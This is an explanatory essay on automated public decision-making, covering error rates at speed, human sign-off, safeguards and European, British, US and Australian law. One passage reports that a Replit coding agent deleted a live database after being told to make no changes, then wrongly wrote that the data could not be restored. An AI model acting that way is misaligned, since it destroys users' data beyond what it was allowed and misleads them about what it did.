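The humanities grant cancellations are better documented because the recipients sued. The federal court's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

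Staff at the endowment had rated its grants for links to subjects the president opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then took the grants that staff had marked as not applicable and pasted a short description of each into ChatGPT. He asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

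ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, objected to cancelling grants when the stated reasons for cancellation showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written those reasons. In one night in early April 2025, DOGE sent 1,208 termination notices bearing his name.

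Some recipients had already made major changes to their plans because of the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, whose $60,000 grant was due to start that May, says the endowment required her to take a year's leave from her university job.

The use of ChatGPT became known only because the judge ordered the government to hand over more documents. In May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

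Thirteen months after DOGE sent the notices, the judge ordered the government to withdraw them, but she did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 5 August she told the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees. The case was still open later that month.

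A more accurate model would have saved few of the grants, because DOGE also cancelled grants without a DEI label and kept only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. ChatGPT had more effect on the written reasons for cancellation than on which grants were cancelled. It supplied links to DEI where staff had found none, so officials did not have to make them up.

### Minutes and seconds

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows how much damage conventional software can do before people understand what is happening. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers in the summer of 2012. Nobody checked the work, and the eighth server still had a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier.

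On 1 August, a setting meant for the new code switched on the old function. That function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but the code that counted completed trades no longer worked with it. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes.

Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts. Its engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the old function run on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute, and later paid a $12 million penalty.

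An AI agent can also take actions that nobody requested. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. By his account, he had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

His instruction had not removed the agent's ability to delete the records. Replit later announced that it would separate test databases from live ones. The harm was small because the deletion could be reversed, whereas Knight had traded real shares and had to take the loss.

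### Why speed changes the harm

A fast system can make fewer mistakes than officials and still do more harm before anyone stops it. Let *N* be the number of cases, *r* the number decided per hour, *e* the share decided wrongly, and *t* the hours until someone stops the process. Then

errors = *e* × (the smaller of *r* × *t* and *N*).

Suppose an agency has 400,000 cases, and someone notices a fault and stops the process after 40 hours.

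| | Officials | System |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided per hour | 40 | 10,000 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Cases decided after 40 hours | 1,600 | 400,000 |
| Errors after 40 hours | 80 | 4,000 |
| Errors if nobody steps in | 20,000 | 4,000 |

After 40 hours, the system has finished the caseload and made 4,000 errors, 50 times as many as the officials have made by then. The officials make two errors an hour, so if nobody corrects them, they reach 4,000 after 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and finish with five times as many errors as the system. The system does more harm in total only if someone would have corrected the officials within that first year. It also gives most people a correct decision years sooner, since the officials would need nearly five years to finish.

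Speed is therefore worse only where errors are shared, noticed late or hard to undo.

Officials can share an error too, for example if their manual is wrong. But when one official misreads a rule, colleagues may still apply it correctly, whereas software repeats the mistake whenever the same facts come up. Shared errors are easier to find, though, once someone knows the cause. Australia could cancel every debt calculated by averaging income with one decision. Finding 20,000 unrelated mistakes by different officials would mean reopening all 400,000 files.

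Robodebt shows that the delay *t* lasts until someone with authority stops the system, even if others notice the error sooner. Measuring the delay in cases instead of hours also helps. If someone had checked the fast system after its first 1,600 decisions, it would have made 16 errors, compared with the officials' 80.

People usually have to correct errors themselves, and automating decisions does not speed up that work. Suppose a tribunal can hear 10 appeals an hour, and every person who is wrongly refused files one. The tribunal can easily keep up with officials who make two errors an hour. If an automated system wrongly refuses 4,000 people at once, hearing their appeals takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. People who have lost their income may not be able to wait that long, and a later refund will not restore a home they lost while waiting.

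### Bad law, bad management and uncounted harm

Defenders of automation reply that these were failures of law and management. Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the averaging by hand. The court based the humanities ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority. Knight could have avoided its loss by having a second person check eight servers.

They are largely right about who was to blame, but automation still affected the scale of the scheme. If officials had instead spent an hour on each of the roughly 433,000 people Robodebt billed, the work would have taken about 217 staff-years. That cost might have deterred the government, and more officials would have had a chance to see that the sums made no sense.

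The defenders also point out that slow systems do harm that nobody counts. In Michigan, for example, a later audit examined how the same unemployment agency handled suspected fraud during the pandemic. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open investigations and had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. If only one in twenty of those roughly 640,000 cases was a genuine claim, the agency had left 32,000 unpaid, close to the estimated number of false accusations under MiDAS.

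That comparison is limited because most of the suspended claims may have been fraudulent, and a delayed payment is usually less harmful than a false accusation with a fourfold penalty. The agency was also still using MiDAS, so its software may have caused some of the delay. But people with genuine claims received no money from the agency while they waited, even though no official had formally decided against them. The agency could estimate how many there were by fully investigating a random sample of a few hundred unpaid cases.

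## Whether human sign-off catches mistakes at speed

Michigan's MiDAS could find people guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. The obvious remedy is to require an official to look, and almost every government AI tool now comes with a promise that one will. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* reports that under the scheme now called PlanAssist, a qualified planning officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision. That review protects applicants only if the officer notices the tool's mistakes while working fast enough to deliver the saving the council wants.

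### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An officer may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or may miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an officer might refuse an extension because the tool misapplied a height limit, or overlook a protected tree because the tool's report omits it. A missed problem is probably harder to catch, since nothing in the report prompts the officer to look. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice even when it is right.

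Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
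|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced doctors did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures measure how doctors respond to advice presented as coming from AI and don't measure the accuracy of any real product.

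Experiments on public decisions have had more mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were about equally likely to follow it whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second study, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, found neither pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory benefit checks had made them more careful.

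These results show that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but people can still trust both too much, and a wrong refusal harms the applicant whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar experiment with Dutch police officers, who used a mock system for predicting crime. They followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these may well overrule a tool that contradicts what they know, but they are unlikely to catch an error they would have made themselves.

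### Advice from language models

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

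| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the weakest chatbots raised average accuracy, and the best raised it by 27 percentage points. This is good evidence for giving staff AI advice. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many people therefore gave up an answer they would probably have got right.

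The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Those with the best chatbots scored at least 20 points lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got 35% wrong. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject even more correct suggestions.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise bad advice from memory. A planning officer, by contrast, can look up the policy. About 37% of participants also failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers face competing demands on their attention in real work too.

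Trials with doctors also cast doubt on whether human review always improves a model's answer. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial, although the model did well alone. In a 2025 trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI advice improved diagnosis, but again doctors with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may make fewer errors, but rarer errors may be harder for a tired reviewer to notice.

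*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial much closer to ordinary government work. Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado often have to question claimants and employers who disagree about why a job ended. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts questions, which adjudicators can edit, remove or add to. They compared adjudicators who used the tool with others who worked unaided on the same kind of real past cases.

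The adjudicators rated the tool highly, and its questions were substantially better than those in the old case files. But in the trial, the group without the tool did just as well and worked just as fast, so the tool would have looked much more successful if there had been no control group. It may still have made different adjudicators' work more consistent.

One possible explanation is that people work more carefully when they know researchers will score the results. If so, English planning officers may also check PlanAssist's reports more carefully during the pilot than they will two years later.

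### How a promise of oversight can protect a bad system

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring an official's approval can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, but an agency can satisfy that wording by having somebody click a button. Another 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and 7 asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

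Green then reviewed research on whether people can do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were actually correct. When American judges overruled the algorithms that advise on pretrial release, they often did so to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Other studies found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

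He concludes from this that requiring a human to approve a tool's output reassures lawmakers who worry about serious mistakes, but doesn't remove the mistakes. In his account, the agency then adopts the tool, and when a mistake hurts somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved it.

Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work rather than facial recognition, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but the chief and the system's suppliers had more control over whether the police used it.

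Courts can fall into the same reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if a score is never allowed to change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it.

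Green's argument applies less well to some planning work. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot look up. He reasonably says that evaluating a prediction can be harder than making one. But a planning officer can look up whether a preservation order covers a tree, usually in less time than it takes to write the report. His objection still applies to judgements such as how much a neighbour's loss of light should matter.

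Imperfect oversight may also be better than what came before. Caseworkers in Los Angeles did somewhat better with a poor chatbot than with none, and Green cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence justifies his demand that an agency show its staff can catch errors before it relies on them to do so, but it doesn't show that sign-off is always useless.

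### Signing off in 1.2 seconds

Human sign-off can involve little scrutiny, as it reportedly did at the American health insurer Cigna. Many US states require an insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, according to a ProPublica article reproduced in material from the North Dakota Legislature (2025). But former Cigna doctors said that reviewers using a system called PxDx saw no patient records.

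ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal figures showing that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

A lawsuit alleges that a Cigna medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Rejecting them at 1.2 seconds each would take 20 hours. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 5,000 hours, the monthly work of about 30 full-time doctors. To spend that long on each claim, Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or reject far fewer.

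Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The speed is strong evidence that nobody read the patients' records, but the share of PxDx refusals that were wrong remains unknown. News reports sometimes mention that patients overturn about 80% of Cigna's refusals, a figure that comes from a different kind of case, in which the insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance.

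### What an unchanged report can mean

The company behind PlanAssist has reported that officers approved more than 70% of its reports without changes, according to OKdiario. That rate could reflect a good tool or inattentive checking, though nothing suggests that English planners approve reports in 1.2 seconds.

Suppose officers receive 1,000 reports and change one only when they spot an error.

| | Wrong reports | Errors caught | Reports left unchanged | Errors remaining |
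|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers | 50 | 40 | 960 | 10 |
| Inattentive officers | 50 | 10 | 990 | 40 |
| Better tool, no checking | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

The inattentive officers leave four times as many errors as the careful ones, yet the share of unchanged reports rises only from 96% to 99%. With the better tool, applicants fare as well as they do with careful officers, even though nobody checks the reports. A rising share of unchanged reports could therefore mean that the tool has improved, that officers have stopped reading, or both.

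PlanAssist's actual rate is harder still to interpret because officers may also rewrite sentences they dislike. If they changed 300 of 1,000 reports, for example, they might have corrected all 300 that were wrong, leaving 700 sound ones. But they might instead have corrected only 10 of 50 wrong reports and reworded 290 good ones, which would leave 40 wrong reports among the 700 they didn't change. The company could make the rate easier to interpret by publishing how many changes altered the recommendation, how many corrected a fact and how many affected only the wording.

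The 58% saving in assessment time has the same weakness. If officers stopped checking reports, they would save more time and approve more reports unchanged, so both figures would improve.

Requiring officers to disagree with the tool at a set rate would not solve the problem. Green notes that British and European regulators have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if officials agree with the machine too often. But officers with an excellent tool should nearly always agree with it, so a quota would make them change correct reports.

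### Testing the checkers

The quickest way to find out whether officers are checking reports is to plant errors in some of them. The ministry could mix these reports in with the ordinary ones and correct the errors before any decision goes out. Some errors should be false statements and others omissions, such as leaving out a tree preservation order.

The ministry would not need to plant many errors. Out of 20, officers who catch 80% would find 16 on average, and officers who catch 20% would find 4. If all the errors are equally easy to spot, the officers who catch 80% have less than a 1 in 300 chance of finding 10 or fewer. The ministry could also include correct reports with surprising recommendations, to see whether officers reject good advice.

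Planted errors can test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, but blind double assessment can reveal others. A second officer assesses the same application without seeing the AI report or the first officer's decision, and an experienced planner examines any disagreement. Planners also disagree when neither uses AI, so in some pairs both officers should work without it to show how much disagreement is normal.

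Time spent per case is easier to record, and the Colorado researchers logged it in seconds, along with every edit. It is most useful for identifying approvals given too quickly for a full check. An officer who reads 250 words a minute needs six minutes for a 1,500-word report, so if she approves it after 90 seconds, she has not read it all. A longer time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the file open while she answered the phone.

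Appeals provide evidence from outside the office, as they did against MiDAS, but only after the harm is done. In planning, they are also rare and only applicants can bring them, so they cannot replace the other tests.

### What officers need in order to check

Officers need a caseload small enough to leave time for proper checks. If an officer has six hours a day for casework and a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can approve 18 reports a day. A manager who expects 40 leaves her nine minutes for each, even if officers are told to review carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice influenced medical professionals' final judgements more when they were under time pressure.

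Overriding a recommendation should also take little more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Some agencies make employees write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm, but require neither for agreeing with it. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a busy employee a reason to let a doubtful recommendation through. Asking for a short reason in both cases would be fairer.

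An officer who finds a mistake needs the authority to stop the decision. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities lacked that authority when DOGE overruled him, and a planning officer would be in a similar position if her manager treated every decision she overrode as a missed target.

Officers also need information that does not come from the tool. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites research showing that the best remedies for automation bias make people verify the output independently. In the paper's comparison of cadets at the US military academy with the general public, the cadets changed their answers less often after receiving advice, perhaps because of their training.

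An officer can catch many more of the tool's errors if she assesses each case independently. If she would be wrong in 5% of cases, for reasons unrelated to the tool's errors, she would be wrong in only two or three of the 50 cases where the tool was wrong. In the other 47 or so, her answer would differ from the tool's and she would know to look again. An officer who starts from the tool's report loses much of this protection because she tends to miss what the report leaves out.

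Green sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice. Doing this for every application would use up most of the time the tool saves, but officers could do it for a random one in ten. If an unaided assessment takes 100 minutes and an assisted one takes 42, the average would rise to about 48 minutes, plus a little time for comparing the results. The council would still save roughly half its assessment time. Its officers would stay in practice, and it would have a running record of how often they and the tool disagreed.

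## Safeguards for fast decisions

An officer who checks one report at a time cannot tell that thousands of others contain the same mistake. She also cannot fix an unlawful rule. Fast decisions therefore need safeguards at other stages too, from long before anyone applies until after the decision takes effect. Some safeguards take months to set up but then add no time to individual cases, while others add weeks to every case.

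### Before the first decision

An automated system needs a law that sets out which decisions it may make and what test it must apply. Lawyers can then compare the system's formula with that test before launch, which guards against a system that works as designed but is unlawful, as Robodebt was. Passing the law may take a year or more, but it doesn't lengthen any individual case.

Testing on past cases guards against ordinary errors. The agency runs the system on cases that officials have already decided, and experienced staff review every case where the results differ, since the old decision may be the wrong one. They should also review some cases where the results agree, in case the system and the officials made the same mistake.

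The number of files tested limits how low an error rate the agency can establish. If the system makes no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen files, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3/*n*. After a clean result on 300 files, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 serious errors in a caseload of 100,000. To rule out more than 100 serious errors with the same confidence, the agency would need a clean result on 3,000 files.

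Test results also go out of date. Caputo's example is a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may do badly on claims involving long COVID. He would treat some software updates as changes to the rule itself. If an update substantially changes how many people the agency refuses, which evidence counts or which groups lose out, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect. Smaller updates would only go into a log. An agency can limit the work of retesting by running the same files through both versions and reading only those where the result changes.

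Publishing the rules lets applicants see in advance whether a project will pass, and lets critics find a bad rule before it produces bad decisions. It also allows the government to consult once on the rule instead of on every case. England already handles many loft conversions this way. National rules permit conversions that add no more than 40 cubic metres to a terraced house, or 50 to other houses, and meet some further conditions. The owner doesn't have to make a planning application, and the council doesn't consult the neighbours.

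Consulting on a rule works well for effects that are similar everywhere, such as the bulk of a loft, but it cannot reveal that one street floods. For larger single-storey rear extensions, England compromises by having the council write to the adjoining neighbours and assess the effect on them only if somebody objects.

For big projects, consultation can happen before the application. German authorities already encourage developers to inform and hear the affected public at that stage. In May 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended letting authorities use what they learn from this in the formal procedure (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses*, 2026). Early consultation still takes time, but it happens while the developer is designing the project and can change it cheaply.

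### At the moment of decision

A simple safeguard is to let the system approve applications but never refuse them. It approves those that meet every published limit and passes the rest to an official, so an overcautious system only sends more people to the ordinary queue.

That queue gets shorter too. The officer in the earlier queue example receives 9 cases a week, which average four hours of work each and take an average of a week from arrival to decision. If a system approves 3 easy cases a week that would have taken her two hours each, the remaining 6 average five hours of work, but their average time from arrival to decision still falls to half a week.

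Automatic approval is safest when it leaves nobody else worse off. According to explanatory notes from the Austrian Parliament, Austrian law already provides for paying family allowance without an application. A mistaken payment costs public money but takes nothing from other parents. In planning, however, a mistaken approval can block light to a neighbour's kitchen. Having officers review only refusals protects the applicant but not the neighbour, so officers should also review any case with a valid objection.

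Deemed approval is riskier because an application counts as approved if officials miss the deadline, so a project may go ahead without anyone having checked it. Where the rule applies, German law normally allows officials three months. Under the committee's text, this period starts only when the documents are complete, and the authority can extend it once if the case is difficult. An applicant could ask for a certificate that the file is complete, which would prevent arguments about when the three months began.

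Sending automated decisions in small batches at first limits the harm from an error that repeats across many cases. An agency that plans to send 400,000 letters could send 500 and check a random 60 before sending more. If a fault affects 5% of cases, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected letter. The checks take 20 hours at 20 minutes each. An agency that finds the fault and stops has 25 people to compensate instead of 20,000. The sample would probably miss a fault that affects one case in 1,000, so the agency should keep checking as it increases the batches. A cap on orders could also have limited Knight Capital's losses.

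### Before the decision takes effect

A useful notice sets out what the agency intends to do, which facts it relied on and how to dispute them. Sending one takes seconds, and the delay comes from giving people time to reply. Without that time, the notice cannot prevent harm. Under MiDAS, Michigan often sent no notice.

A waiting period delays a project less if it overlaps with work the applicant has to do anyway. A homeowner who receives permission may still need six weeks to find a builder.

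Some appeals suspend the decision until somebody has heard them. This can be expensive, so it matters which cases qualify. Take a benefit of *b* pounds a week and a hearing *w* weeks away. Let *e* be the share of cuts that are wrong and *H* the harm that a wrong cut does beyond the lost money, such as an eviction. Continuing to pay is worthwhile if

*e* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *b*.

The right-hand side is the average overpayment when the cut was correct, assuming the agency never recovers the money. Suppose the benefit is £100 a week, the hearing is eight weeks away and 10% of all cuts are wrong. Suspending every cut is worthwhile only if *H* is more than £7,200. If the agency suspends only the cuts that people appeal against, and half of those are wrong, *H* only has to be more than £800. Suspension is therefore much easier to justify when an appeal triggers it, though this misses people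 too ill or frightened to appeal.

An appeal also has to reach someone who can change the result. For most of a year, an automated tool determined home support packages for older Australians, and officials could not override it even when they believed it was wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes reviews in which even a tribunal could only order another assessment, which then went through the same system. Reassessment might correct a wrong answer on a form, but a fault in the formula would produce the same result again. After complaints and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed staff to override the tool, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

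### After the decision

A log records the facts the system used, the version that was running, the rule it applied and the result. Software can produce one with almost no extra work. Without a log, an agency that discovers a fault may not be able to tell whom the fault affected.

Sampling finds mistakes that nobody appeals against, including wrongful approvals. The blind checks used to test officers would work here too.

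A stop mechanism needs a numerical threshold that triggers it and a named person with the authority to use it. Suppose an agency checks 100 random decisions a month and pauses the system if 5 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 300 months. If the rate has risen to 10%, a single month's sample has about a 98% chance of triggering the pause. A pause should leave people in the less harmful position, so debt collection should stop but benefit payments should continue.

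When an agency loses an appeal because of a fault in its system, it should have to search its log and correct every other case the fault affected, without waiting to be asked. An ordinary appeal corrects only one case. If a faulty formula costs 10,000 people money and 300 of them win their appeals, the other 9,700 remain out of pocket.

Cancelling every decision the system has made is sometimes the wrong remedy. Caputo warns that it could leave millions of people waiting while the agency redoes cases that the fault didn't affect. He suggests that courts could often leave the decisions in place and order the agency to fix the problem. But he thinks cancellation might be necessary if the system had systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

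### A loft, a benefit and a demolition

The same software could help decide on a loft conversion, a benefit cut and a permit to demolish an old cinema, but these decisions should not be made at the same speed. The right speed depends on whether anyone can undo the decision, what people are likely to dispute, and who suffers if it is wrong.

| | Loft conversion | Benefit cut | Cinema demolition |
|---|---|---|---|
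| Reversibility | The owner can alter the loft, at a cost | The agency can refund money but cannot undo an eviction | None |
| Likely dispute | Measurements, or loss of light | Whether the agency's figures are right | Whether the building is worth keeping |
| Who bears a mistake | The applicant or a few neighbours | A person with little money | The whole town |
| Who decides | The system if the case is clear and unopposed, otherwise an officer | An official, unless the claimant agrees to the cut | An officer or a committee |
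| When it takes effect | At once | After four weeks, or after any appeal | After six weeks, or when a court allows it |

If a loft extension is slightly too big for the national allowance, the owner has to apply for permission. In an automated system, software would check the drawings the same day, and the neighbours would get their 21 days to comment. On day 22, the system would compare the plans with limits the council had already published and consulted on. If the plans met those limits and nobody had raised a valid objection, the owner would get permission that day, 34 days before the usual deadline. If a neighbour wrote that the drawings understated the height of the roof, an officer would look at the case. England would have to change its rules to allow this, because only officers can currently decide householder applications.

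A benefit cut can start with tax data suggesting that a claimant earned more than she reported. The system calculates the new amount in seconds and sends her the figures, including the employer and dates it relied on. Her payments stay the same for four weeks, and if she agrees with the figures, the cut then takes effect. If she disputes them, her payments stay the same until an official with the power to change the result has decided. If she doesn't reply, an official telephones her before approving the cut, because she may be in hospital or have moved house. A rise in her benefit could take effect the same day.

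The cinema's demolition permit needs the most time because nobody can rebuild the original building. Software can search the heritage records immediately, and it could automatically block the demolition if it finds a match, since an official can lift a mistaken block the next morning. But it should never issue the permit. An officer should make that decision after visiting the site and considering what people said in the consultation.

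Planning permission in England normally takes effect immediately, although opponents have six weeks to ask a court to review it. Permission for demolitions could instead take effect only after those six weeks. The owner could use the time to disconnect the gas and survey the building for asbestos, so much of the wait would not delay the project.

### What European and British law requires

Legislators have adopted some of these safeguards, but unevenly. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, have the person's explicit consent, or are authorised by a law that protects people's rights. The last exception lets governments automate significant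 decisions if they legislate first. The article protects the person whose data the system processes, so it probably offers little to a neighbour harmed by an automatically approved building extension.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation might count as the decision if planning officers rarely do more than sign it. But the case was about credit scores, and the court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply.

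Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, its version of Article 22 largely prohibited solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them comment, ask for a human to step in and contest the result. These safeguards don't automatically pause the decision, so an agency could cut a benefit before hearing the complaint.

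The stricter rules still apply to sensitive information such as health data, according to the lawyer Lee Ramsay. A cut based on medical records therefore faces tighter limits than one based on earnings. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that a decision still counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Approving a case in 1.2 seconds would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making*, the law firm Wiggin takes the length of the draft as a sign that organisations still have many requirements to meet.

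Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and officials have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A check against fixed dimensions could meet the second condition, but English planning decisions would not, because officers weigh considerations against each other. Germany has separate rules for tax and social benefits. Austria's general procedure act requires a human to approve each decision, though a draft published in 2026 addresses full automation.

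The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI used to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public benefits. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on its output, override a result and stop the system. Public bodies must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

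These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act's list does not mention ordinary building permits. The act also probably excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover another scheme like Robodebt. Article 22 could apply to such a scheme because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the system uses AI.

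### The United States and Australia

The US government regulates its own use of AI mainly through a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who oversee them and offer a way to appeal, although senior officials can waive requirements. In the government inventory that Caputo cites, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact.

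The memorandum doesn't cover state agencies like the one that ran MiDAS in Michigan. Caputo also wants to put such requirements into administrative law, so that people harmed by a badly tested system could challenge the testing in court.

American courts already enforce an older safeguard, the duty to give reasons. A federal agency that denies an application must generally give brief grounds, and a judge can cancel a decision that the agency has not reasonably explained. The Department of the Interior has ordered its staff to keep a "human-in-the-loop" when they use AI. In *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond advises early users to keep records that explain the human part of the decision, because a project's opponents may go to court over the use of AI. Such records would have revealed sooner that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling the humanities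 grants.

Australia has not enacted all the safeguards it promised for automated decisions. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for these decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, and in July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. In early November the government had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

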